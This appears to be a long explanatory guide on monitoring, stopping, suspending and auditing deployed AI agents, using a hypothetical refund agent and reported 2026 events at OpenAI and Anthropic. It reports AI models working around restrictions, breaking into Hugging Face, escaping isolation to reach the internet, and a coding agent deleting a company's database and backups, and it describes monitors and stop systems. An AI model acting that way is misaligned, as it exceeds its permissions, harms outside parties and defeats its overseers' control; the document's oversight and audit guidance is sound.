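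These figures assume that staff or software check every conversation on the same day. If the retailer relies on its 5% sample, it expects to find one serious error every two days at the accepted rate, and one a day if that rate doubles. A trigger of four errors in a day would take 53 days on average to catch the doubling, by which time the agent's errors would have cost the retailer more than $500,000. Adding up the errors at the end of each week and acting on eight or more works better. It gives a false alarm about once in 260 days and catches a doubling in about 17 days, though the retailer still loses about $150,000 more than it would by checking every conversation.

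Large faults are easier to catch. If the error rate rises tenfold to 1%, the sample contains about five serious errors a day, and a trigger set at four a day detects the change in less than two days on average. The retailer can use both the daily and weekly triggers if it accepts a few more false alarms.

The retailer also has to allow for errors that its checks miss. Suppose staff check every conversation but notice only half the serious errors. If serious errors doubled from 10 to 20 a day, staff would find only 10, the number the retailer had agreed to accept, and a trigger at 20 would take 290 days on average to catch the doubling. The retailer can estimate how many errors the checks miss by planting some and counting how many staff find. If staff miss half, a trigger at 12 would catch the doubling in about three days, with a false alarm about every six months.

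The Poisson model is only an approximation because errors are not always independent. One faulty instruction can cause 30 identical errors in an afternoon, so the alarm will sound more often than the model predicts, though usually for a good reason. The retailer should also recalculate the trigger for its busiest days, because if conversations double before Christmas, 20 serious errors in a day would be normal.

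Under a second limit in the review record, the agent loses its approval if serious errors average more than 10 a day over a week. An agent with a long-run average of exactly 10 a day would exceed this limit in almost half of all weeks. That is strict but reasonable, because 10 was the most the committee would accept, and it had reason to hope for fewer after the clean test. An agent that exceeds the weekly limit goes back to the committee, whereas 20 errors in a day stop refunds at once.

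### Handling an incident

Suppose one Tuesday the agent starts sending customers return labels with other people's names and addresses. The first sign is a message from a customer. The employee who reads it needs to know where to report it and should write down the time, because legal deadlines may run from that moment. By 2.10 p.m. staff have found 20 such labels, enough to reach the trigger.

The supervisor on duty then has to contain the harm. She stops the agent from issuing labels and refunds but lets it go on answering questions. She doesn't know the cause yet, so she may be stopping more than necessary. She also cancels unused labels and any suspicious refunds still within the 24-hour hold.

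Sometimes the harm is done before anyone can react. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes how an AI coding agent deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, a car rental platform, on 24 April. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, was still working to restore service 30 hours later. A supervisor with a stop button would probably have been too late, so the company needed backups that the agent couldn't reach.

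Before anyone repairs the agent or rolls it back, staff should save the conversations, the exact version of the model and its instructions, the permissions in force, and the records of every program the agent used. They also have to switch off automatic deletion and ask the developer to keep its logs. Restarting everything first may stop the errors but destroy the only record of what caused them.

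To find the cause, engineers compare the time of the first error with recent changes and try to reproduce the fault on a copy of the system. They discover that at 9.30 that morning another team updated the program that prints labels. The fault came from this update, so replacing the model would not have helped. The engineers should also ask why the retailer's controls failed, since nobody retested the agent after the update. They then search the records since 9.30 for faulty labels that nobody has reported, and find 64 in total.

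Meanwhile, under EU law, the retailer has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the customers if the risk to them is high. Frontier developers have further duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents to the state under California's SB 53. Staff can meet these deadlines more easily if they already have a contact list and a draft letter.

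The retailer should write down its conditions for restarting while the system is still off, before the lost savings make everyone impatient. For the labels, they could be:

- Engineers can reproduce the fault on a copy and show that the repair removes it.
- The agent passes a new test for mismatched labels, which becomes part of every later review.
- The team that runs the label program has agreed to announce future updates.
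- Labels and refunds return for 5% of customers for two days before everyone gets them back.
- A risk specialist, as well as the risk owner, confirms that the agent has met the other conditions.

If staff investigate the 20 errors and find nothing in common among them, the alarm may have been false. The retailer can then restart the system the same day, but it should monitor it more closely for a week.

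### Who may stop a system, and how to practise

The retailer should name the people who may switch off refunds without asking anyone, because it can't assemble a committee at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. They could include the head of customer service, the deputy, the call centre supervisor on duty and the security staff on call. The payment software can also stop refunds automatically when the count reaches the trigger. More people should have to approve restarting refunds than stopping them.

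People who can stop a system have to believe they won't suffer for an honest mistake. A supervisor who has to defend a needless $20,000 stop to an angry manager will hesitate the next time. Toyota is known for letting any assembly-line worker pull a cord to call for help, and the line stops if the problem takes too long to solve.

Some systems are dangerous to switch off. If a hospital uses AI to put the most urgent scans first, a sudden stop could delay treatment for a stroke patient. The hospital needs to give staff the authority to switch to a manual procedure and have enough people on duty to carry it out.

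A company can test the arrangement with a drill at least once a quarter, sometimes at night. The organiser sends the supervisor a fake alert without warning and times how long the payment software takes to refuse a test refund. A drill may reveal that the supervisor's password has expired, that the deputy is on holiday, or that refunds already in the queue still go out after the switch is off. It should also test the fallback, because a telephone line that is adequate on an ordinary day may be unable to handle thousands of extra calls.

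Companies often take hours to contain incidents involving AI agents. Technology executives surveyed by IBM reported about nine agent incidents per organisation each year that took more than four hours to contain. At its cap of $10,000 an hour, the refund agent could issue $40,000 in wrong refunds during a four-hour delay.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI suspended one of its models in 2026 and later brought it back. The model could work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a famous conjecture in geometry, so the company had good reason to keep using it. OpenAI described the suspension and return on 20 July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

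OpenAI first gave the model only to a limited number of users inside the company and monitored what it did. The model sometimes worked around restrictions to finish its task. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met an obstacle, and OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed the new behaviour. The company then paused access to the model.

During the pause, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also changed its monitoring to examine the whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something the user would never have approved. The new monitor can pause the model and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.

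Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards and was adjusting the monitor to interrupt users less often without weakening it.

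Most of these decisions were sound. OpenAI started small, stopped the model after learning something new, and tested the repair before restarting. But it published no catch rate or pass mark, and it didn't say how long the pause lasted or who ordered it. Replaying known failures also reveals little about new ones, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model might act differently in a replay. The user who receives an alert may also be an unreliable judge, because they want the task finished.

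OpenAI later wrote that the monitoring also had not covered all work in which models used tools, and that it had concentrated on employees' use of its models and on the largest training runs. That same July, models that were being tested broke into Hugging Face.

### Monitoring and Control Room

OpenAI extended its monitoring after the breach. In the system it described in August, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as the model produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing power. These examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can see. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. This is expensive enough that a company under pressure to cut costs could be tempted to reduce coverage.

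On 18 November, OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* how far its monitoring had spread. According to a Japanese report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external uses, and in every internal use that involves tools. If a monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and stops the work automatically.

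A monitor with wide coverage may still fail to recognise bad behaviour. The British AI Security Institute's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that researchers don't understand their limits well, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Deployers have an advantage here because they can check some outcomes without interpreting the model's reasoning. The retailer, for example, can compare the money that went out with the parcels that came in.

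A monitor also achieves little if nobody acts on its alerts. On 20 September an agent that OpenAI was training got past its isolation and reached the internet. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the alert came about 12 minutes after the agent first succeeded, and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI already had a 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm. If it applied to this alert, staff were about two hours late.

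OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and decided not to resume training that model. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

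In November OpenAI announced a faster way to stop its research models. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research workloads, such as training runs and tests, and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), explains how it works. When a monitor finds a problem, it either raises an alert or orders a stop, depending on the risk. A stop order adds the job's identification number to a list. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks the list and refuses. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because that software briefly stores earlier permissions, a delay OpenAI is trying to remove.

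The stop works even if researchers haven't built an off switch into their own programs. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service returns. This refusal rule covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research. Models that serve customers run on separate systems, and OpenAI says it can already take those models offline.

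Stopping everything when the stop system fails is a good default, and the retailer could copy it by having the payment software refuse refunds whenever monitoring is down. But every breakdown then halts work, and frustrated engineers may ask for a way around the rule. The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop, so in September Control Room would have shortened the delay only if a monitor had triggered the stop itself or a person had decided sooner. OpenAI has not yet published an account of Control Room stopping a real incident.

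### Whether companies learn from incidents

In IBM's autumn 2026 survey, 80% of executives reported an AI incident that had reached the top of their organisation, and 40% of those executives (32% of all those surveyed) also reported a change of policy.

However, a policy change is a poor measure of learning, since a company could rewrite its policy after every incident and never check whether anyone follows it. In the same survey, 30% of executives said they would need real-time monitoring and audit records of what agents do, according to the Korean report *AI 사고는 이사회까지 갔는데⋯거버넌스 바꾼 기업은 40%* (최, 2026). Without such records, a company will have trouble working out what to learn from an incident.

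Research from other industries suggests that organisations learn from failure, though the effect can fade. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found in 2010 that organisations that launch rockets into orbit improved more after failed launches than after successful ones. In 2015 Pamela Haunschild and two colleagues found that drug companies turned their attention to safety after a serious error and then gradually drifted back towards innovation. These findings may not apply fully to AI, because a failed launch is obvious but a company may never notice that its AI agent has leaked an address.

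In 2026, OpenAI appears to have improved its detection of incidents more quickly than its prevention. In September an agent again escaped from an isolated environment, less than three months after the Hugging Face breach, so the company had not solved the underlying problem. But its monitors flagged the escape within minutes, and staff ended the run the same day. OpenAI now investigates any failure of its safeguards, even if nobody is harmed. Any employee may also propose that the company publish an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement.

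A company can measure its own learning more directly than IBM did. It can track how many incidents had a cause it had seen before, how many repairs were late, and how long each stop took. The total number of incidents is harder to interpret, because it often rises when monitoring improves or employees become more willing to report mistakes. A board that treats every rise as a failure will encourage managers to report fewer incidents.

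## Deciding whether to continue, restrict or suspend

A trigger can switch off the refund agent within minutes, but managers then have to decide whether to restart it unchanged, limit it, or keep it off until someone repairs it. In IBM's autumn survey, 56% of executives said that when their rules lagged behind their AI, they continued using it within agreed limits. That is often sensible, but it can cost more than stopping if the limits don't work.

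### Comparing the options

Suppose the developer updates the agent's model, and serious errors double from 10 to 20 a day, or 0.2% of conversations. Managers should first exclude any option that could cause more harm than the board has agreed to accept, however profitable it looks. If some of the new errors leak customers' addresses and the board tolerates no leaks, the agent can't keep its access to addresses.

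Suppose instead that no error leaks anything. The retailer can then compare the remaining options in dollars. The agent saves $20,000 a day, and each serious error costs $1,500. Employees could also approve the 1,000 riskiest conversations each day, at a cost of $2,000.

| Option | Saving | Cost of approval | Harm from errors | Result per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | $20,000 | $0 | 20 errors, $30,000 | −$10,000 |
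| Add approval that catches 80% of serious errors | $20,000 | $2,000 | 4 errors, $6,000 | +$12,000 |
| Add approval that catches 30% | $20,000 | $2,000 | 14 errors, $21,000 | −$3,000 |
| Suspend the agent | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If approval catches a share c of the serious errors, the daily result is $20,000 − $2,000 − $30,000 × (1 − c). This is zero when c is 40%, so the retailer would do better to suspend the agent if approval catches less than that. But at 40%, 12 serious errors a day would still go uncaught, more than the average of 10 allowed in the release review. Approval therefore has to catch at least half of the errors, and at exactly half the retailer would gain $3,000 a day.

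The retailer shouldn't assume that employee review will catch half of the errors. If it picked the 1,000 conversations at random, employees who noticed every error in them would catch only 10% of the total. If software picks the conversations and 90% of the errors are among them, employees have to notice 56% of those errors to catch half of the total. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, testers rejected fewer than 14% of dangerous commands.

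Suspension comes to zero only if the employees who take over make no serious errors. If they would make five a day, the retailer should count only the agent's errors beyond those five, and continuing unchanged would lose $2,500 a day instead of $10,000. Suspension also requires enough employees to take over, or customers will wait for hours.

Two other options may be better. If the developer still offers the old version, the retailer could go back to it, with 10 errors and a gain of $5,000 a day. The retailer could also switch off only refunds and have employees handle the 2,000 conversations a day that involve a refund. The agent would still save $16,000 a day on the other conversations. Switching off refunds would be better than full suspension if refunds cause more than 47% of the serious errors, and better than approval that catches 80% of those errors if refunds cause more than 87% of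 them.

### Delay and the value of a trial

Managers often don't know which row of the table applies. Suppose the old version is no longer available, the developer needs 30 days to repair the model, and managers think approval is equally likely to catch 80% or 30% of serious errors. Assume for simplicity that full suspension is the only alternative. If the retailer used approval for all 30 days, it would gain $135,000 on average. But if approval caught only 30% of serious errors, it would lose $90,000 and exceed its error limit for the whole month.

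A five-day trial with 20% of customers would avoid most of that loss. If approval works badly, the retailer loses $3,000 during the trial and suspends the agent for the other 25 days. If it works well, the retailer gains $12,000 during the trial and $300,000 afterwards. The two outcomes average $154,500, which is $19,500 more than without a trial.

The retailer can plant 20 fake errors among all the conversations in the trial, which tests both the software that picks conversations and the employees who read them. An approval system that catches 80% of errors would find about 16, and one that catches 30% would find about six. With a pass mark of 11, the first system would have less than a 2% chance of failing, and the second would have less than a 2% chance of passing.

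If approval works well, a trial also costs the retailer $9,600 a day in gains it would have made at full volume. With a repair only ten days away, a trial would reduce the average gain from $45,000 to $34,500, though the retailer might still want one in order to stay within its error limit.

### Harms that don't fit the sums

Average gains and losses are a good guide when a company faces many small losses and can recover from each, but a poor guide to a loss it cannot undo. Suppose an agent earns money every month but has a 1% chance each month of a leak that would bankrupt the company. After two years, the chance of bankruptcy is 21%. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when one choice is irreversible and better information is on its way, it is worth giving up some expected gain to keep the other choice open. Suspending the agent keeps the company's options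 open, because it can reverse a mistaken suspension the next morning.

These calculations also leave out harm that the company doesn't pay for, such as the harm to a customer whose new address reaches a violent former partner. The same problem arises for developers. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were trying to score higher on a test of hacking skill, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI stood to learn from the test, but Hugging Face, which had no say in it, had to deal with the intrusion.

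Sometimes nobody knows how likely a disaster is. Suppose a developer expects to earn $1 billion from a new model that might cause a $1 trillion disaster. The expected gain exceeds the expected loss only if the chance of disaster is below one in 1,000. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 3,000 harmless releases of similar models to show this with 95% confidence. It has had perhaps a few dozen, each of a different model. Managers can therefore make the release look good or bad by choosing a probability that nobody can check.

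For such harms, a company does better to set a limit in advance that no profit can override, and to ask for evidence that the system stays within it. But delay can also do irreversible harm. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Delaying AI that speeds up medical research could cause deaths in the same way. This is a strong reason to restrict a system rather than suspend it when the benefits are medical and the restriction works, but a weak reason when the benefit is a faster refund.

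### How large the benefits are

Companies tend to question their estimates of harm more than their estimates of benefit. The retailer believes that its agent saves $2 per conversation. If the true saving is $1, the agent saves only $10,000 a day, and even the old version lost money because its 10 serious errors cost $15,000. After the update, approval would have to catch 73% of serious errors, rather than 40%, to be better than suspending the agent.

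Research on customer service is fairly encouraging. In a 2025 paper, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues studied 5,172 human support agents at a software company that gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, they resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced agents gained most, while the most experienced gained little speed and lost slightly in quality. The assistant used a model from around 2020, so a current one might do much better. But the assistant helped employees instead of replacing them, so the result doesn't show how much the refund agent saves.

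Klarna, a Swedish payments company, used AI to replace much of its customer service. In 2024 it said its assistant was doing the work of 700 people. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began hiring people again for customers who wanted to speak to a person.

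Users can misjudge how much time AI saves them. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR repeated the experiment later that year and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first study were about 18% faster with AI, and new participants about 4% faster. Both estimates were uncertain enough that there may have been no gain. METR thought the estimates were probably too low, because many programmers didn't submit tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

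The situation is different at a company with the strongest models. In autumn 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the speedup (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)).

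Across whole economies, researchers have found much smaller effects. In 2025, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the researchers found no measurable effect on pay or hours and ruled out average effects larger than about 2%. In February 2026, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues published a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said AI had not affected their company's employment or productivity in the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

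These averages include companies that had barely started, and models have improved a great deal since most of the data was collected, so they don't show that the retailer's agent is worthless. But they are a good reason to measure the saving directly. The retailer can send a random 5% of conversations to employees and compare the full cost with the agent's, including the cost of repeat contacts from customers. It hasn't yet saved anything if the employees freed up by the agent stay on the payroll with nothing else to do.

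### Banning AI tools

A company worried about outside chatbots may ban them altogether. Samsung, the best-known example, let engineers in its chip business use ChatGPT in spring 2023, and within about three weeks some had reportedly pasted in confidential source code and the contents of a meeting. In May, Samsung banned generative AI tools on company devices and internal networks because it could not retrieve or delete data held on another company's servers. The ban was closer to a suspension, since Samsung described it as temporary and in November presented Gauss, its own model that employees could use.

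Many employees say they ignore bans on AI tools. In 2025 the security-training company Anagram surveyed 500 American employees, and 45% said they had used AI tools at work that their employer had banned. The same year, researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which almost half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy. Anagram sells training to prevent this behaviour, and neither survey shows what the employees would have done without a rule. A ban could still have reduced use, for example from 80% of employees to 45%, though the remaining use would be harder to monitor.

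Better evidence comes from Italy, where the data protection authority cut the country off from ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose in Italy. So at least some people quickly evade a ban. An employer, unlike Italy, can dismiss people who do this, but it can't see what they do on their personal phones.

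A narrow ban with an approved alternative is probably safer than a general ban. The retailer could forbid staff from putting customer data in outside chatbots, pay for a tool that keeps the data private, and explain the difference to them. A general ban makes more sense for a few weeks after a leak, while the company finds out what happened and chooses a replacement.

Suspending the refund agent doesn't raise the same problem, because nobody can use it once the payment software rejects its requests. But call-centre employees who have to handle 10,000 more conversations a day may use their own chatbots to help write replies. The retailer should have an approved writing tool ready before it suspends the agent.

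### What slowing down has cost developers

Developers suspended or delayed parts of their own work several times in 2026.

| Developer and occasion | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face breach | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, after the same breach and early results from Astra | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
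| OpenAI, after an agent reached the internet in September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until 1 October |
| Anthropic, after three incidents that it disclosed in July | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, without a specific incident | Pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

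OpenAI also held back some smaller work for longer. Immediately after the breach, it stopped running frontier models on its research systems wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each job before letting it resume, and moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first. In August the company wrote that the changes had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figures.

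Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI has not said what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot work out the total cost. According to The Next Web, the company will not pass the cost on to customers, although it doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030.

These costs did not keep OpenAI out of the market. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. Astra went on sale less than four weeks after OpenAI announced the slowdown. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished product. After its September stop, it said on 23 October that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models under tighter rules, with no internet access during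 frontier training (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

Anthropic was slower to disclose its first pause. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company said in August that it did not need to slow down, then revealed on 1 September that it too had stopped some training, along with outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. Most of the training had resumed by then.

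Anthropic's November delay was more deliberate. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the company wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve the next model's alignment. More than 100 technical employees moved from making models more capable to projects such as alignment (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Over six weeks, 100 people can do about 12 person-years of work. Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He promised to extend it if safety progress by January was not good enough.

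Anthropic's delay to pretraining will probably do little to postpone dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research and development continues while pretraining is on hold. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. He sees more promise in Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. He predicts that keeping this rule for the whole period in which AI speeds up AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks.

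Such forecasts depend on a model of how AI research accelerates, and nobody can yet test that model. Still, it is plausible that a pause in one stage of work can be expensive for the company and give outsiders very little extra time. A better measure of Anthropic's delay is whether the company's security and alignment have improved by January.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, less than two weeks after they first went on sale, so investors did not obviously punish the company for it. Other news may explain the rise, and investors might have reacted very differently to a six-month delay. Amodei has claimed that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that it sometimes makes such sacrifices but points out that at other times it doesn't.

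Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions, and that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that a developer should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard rather than stop for a fixed period. Toner's rule is better for a single company, because a fixed period such as two weeks may be too short to repair a fault or longer than necessary, and a fixed end date gives researchers no reason to finish the repair.

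### Competition and the antitrust suit

Developers may not slow down even if they would all like to. When two developers compete, one that pauses may lose customers and staff to a rival that continues, while one that continues can take the lead if its rival pauses. Each therefore does better by continuing, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that both paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

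In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research.

The pauses of 2026 suggest that the dilemma is weaker for short delays. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work without waiting for the other, and neither visibly fell behind. Safer models can also help a company win customers, which reduces the commercial harm of a delay. But nobody has tested whether a company would stop for six months while a competitor released better models.

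An agreement to slow down would remove some of the pressure, but it could be illegal. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported this the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would require, which makes a paid subscription worth less (Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)).

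*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to "collective restraint" in place of each company's own accountability. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. By that reasoning, OpenAI's pauses were lawful, and so was Anthropic's later delay if Anthropic decided on it alone.

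To win, the plaintiffs must first prove an agreement. Under American law, similar behaviour by competitors is not enough, and four executives can publicly favour a slowdown without promising one another anything. If there was an agreement, safety may be a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. Courts have been more tolerant of industry safety standards that leave companies free to compete, so an agreement on how to test models would be easier to defend than one on how fast to improve them.

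Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and the accord he signed later that month contains no agreement on pace. Lawyers are likely to advise caution about joint pauses until a court or Congress settles the matter.

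An ordinary deployer can suspend its own AI system without antitrust risk. Its competitors may gain, but in the refund agent's case by no more than $12,000 a day, which a large retailer can afford. A deployer should be more careful if a trade association proposes that all its members jointly stop using such agents.

### When to suspend

Restriction is usually the better choice if it works, because the company keeps part of the benefit and goes on learning how the system behaves. A company should suspend the system, or the function that causes the harm, if any of these conditions holds:

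- **The possible harm is beyond the board's risk appetite, and no tested restriction prevents it.** Savings can't make up for a harm that the board has refused to accept.
- **Serious errors continue and nobody knows why.** A restriction has to block the cause. If employees approve large refunds while the fault is in small ones, the losses go on.
- **The system has got past a control that the restriction depends on.** OpenAI resumed its test after a quick repair, and its agents then broke into Hugging Face.
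- **The company can't see what the system is doing.** Without logs or working monitors, it can't tell whether a restriction holds.
- **Every workable restriction costs more than it saves.** Below a catch rate of 40%, the retailer would be paying employees to approve an agent that loses money.
- **The law requires it.** From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will sometimes require this of deployers of high-risk systems.

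If a sudden stop would be more dangerous than the fault, as it could be for a hospital's urgent scans, the company should switch to a manual procedure in steps, starting with the people the fault could hurt most.

Each suspension also needs a deadline for a final decision, perhaps 90 days away. If the system still doesn't meet the conditions for restarting by then, the board should decide whether to pay for more repairs or withdraw it. Without a deadline, the retailer may keep paying for a model it doesn't use while the employees who know how to repair the agent move to other work.

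## Checking that the controls work: internal audit, outside assessors and staff who report concerns

Managers who decide whether to restart or restrict an AI system rely heavily on reports from the people who run it. When the head of customer service reports that employees approve every refund above $200, someone with no stake in the answer should check. Internal auditors, outside assessors or an employee who has noticed a problem can do this.

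### Setting up an internal audit

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) adapts the internal audit profession's standards to frontier developers. No developer has yet tested the design, but most of it would also suit companies that deploy AI.

The board first approves a charter that lets the auditors see any record, question any employee and report to the directors without edits from management. The charter should also stop auditors from checking their own work. For example, an engineer who built a control that blocks duplicate refunds should wait at least a year before auditing it, even though she knows it best.

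A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or do both. Employees know the company's systems, and showing them secrets is less risky, while outsiders may be more credible and have skills the company lacks. Gomez and colleagues prefer a head of audit inside the company who brings in specialists for particular audits. For example, a retailer whose auditors know more about accounts than about language models could hire a specialist for a few weeks a year.

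How much auditors can conclude depends on what they can see. Policies and minutes show what the company intends, but to find out whether a control works, auditors need incident records, interviews with the people who use it, and often system logs. A developer's most sensitive material, such as model weights, could do catastrophic harm if stolen, so technical auditors could examine it in a secure environment that prevents copying. If the company still refuses access, the auditors should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance.

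The auditors choose what to audit by tracing the steps that could lead to a serious harm. With the refund agent, a fraudster sends a forged receipt, the agent accepts it, the payment software checks for a returned parcel, and an employee approves the refund if it is large. The auditors could examine any control along the way, and they pick those that protect against the worst harm and that they have least reason to trust. The paper's sample plan for a frontier developer allots 100 days to the developer's tests for dangerous cyber capabilities, 100 to the software that blocks harmful output, and 80 to incident response.

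Audits of how a company makes decisions cost less than audits of models, and their findings stay valid for longer. But they can be falsely reassuring when used alone. In 2017, intruders broke into Equifax, a credit agency, through a known flaw it had not repaired, despite its written policies for handling security incidents.

Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year. Frontier developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, according to the paper, so an audit's findings can be out of date well before the next audit. The paper suggests more frequent audits after a serious incident, and quick reviews of six to eight weeks when a new problem appears. But every audit takes engineers away from repairing faults, so a company should keep the extra audits for its riskiest systems.

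### Testing 30 release approvals

Suppose the second retailer approved 200 releases last year, including new instructions and new permissions. The auditors pick 30 at random and check the file for each.

| What the file should contain | How the auditors check it |
|---|---|
| An approval from before the release | They compare its date with the log of the software that puts new versions into use. |
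| Test results for the released version | They compare the model version and the exact instructions in the test report with those that went live. |
| Pass marks set before the test | They look up when someone last edited the pass marks. |
| A valid vote | They compare the votes with the committee's charter and confirm that the risk owner did not vote. |
| Proof that the retailer met each condition | They ask for payment records showing who approved refunds above $200. |

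The auditors also pick 30 releases from the software's log and look for the approval behind each, because a sample drawn from approvals can't include a release that nobody approved. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the joint safety board had reviewed it, and only a check that starts from releases would have found the missing review.

If 20 of the 200 approvals lacked something, a random sample of 30 would have only about a 3% chance of missing them all. If only four did, the chance would be 52%. A sample of 30 is therefore likely to catch frequent lapses but could easily miss rare ones, so the auditors should also check every approval of a high-risk system.

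Suppose three of the 30 files fail. In two, the team had tested an older version, and in the third, the committee approved the release two days after it went live. The share of faulty approvals among all 200 is then probably between 3% and 25%. The auditors' report to the board could include this entry:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rating | High |
| Finding | Staff released two versions that nobody had tested, and one before its approval. |
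| Possible harm | A faulty version could reach 10,000 customers a day. |
| Recommendation | The release software should reject any version that does not match an approved test. |
| Management's reply | Agreed. The head of engineering will make the change by 28 February. |

In March the auditors themselves try to release an untested version on a copy of the system, and they sample 15 new approvals. They close the finding only if the software blocks the release and the files for all 15 approvals are complete.

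Complete files don't show that the tests were any good, so someone with technical skill should also repeat a few of the tests. The paper suggests that auditors at a frontier developer look for documented cases in which the safety framework stopped or changed a decision. If they find none in two years, the board should ask whether the framework has any effect.

### Four kinds of outside check

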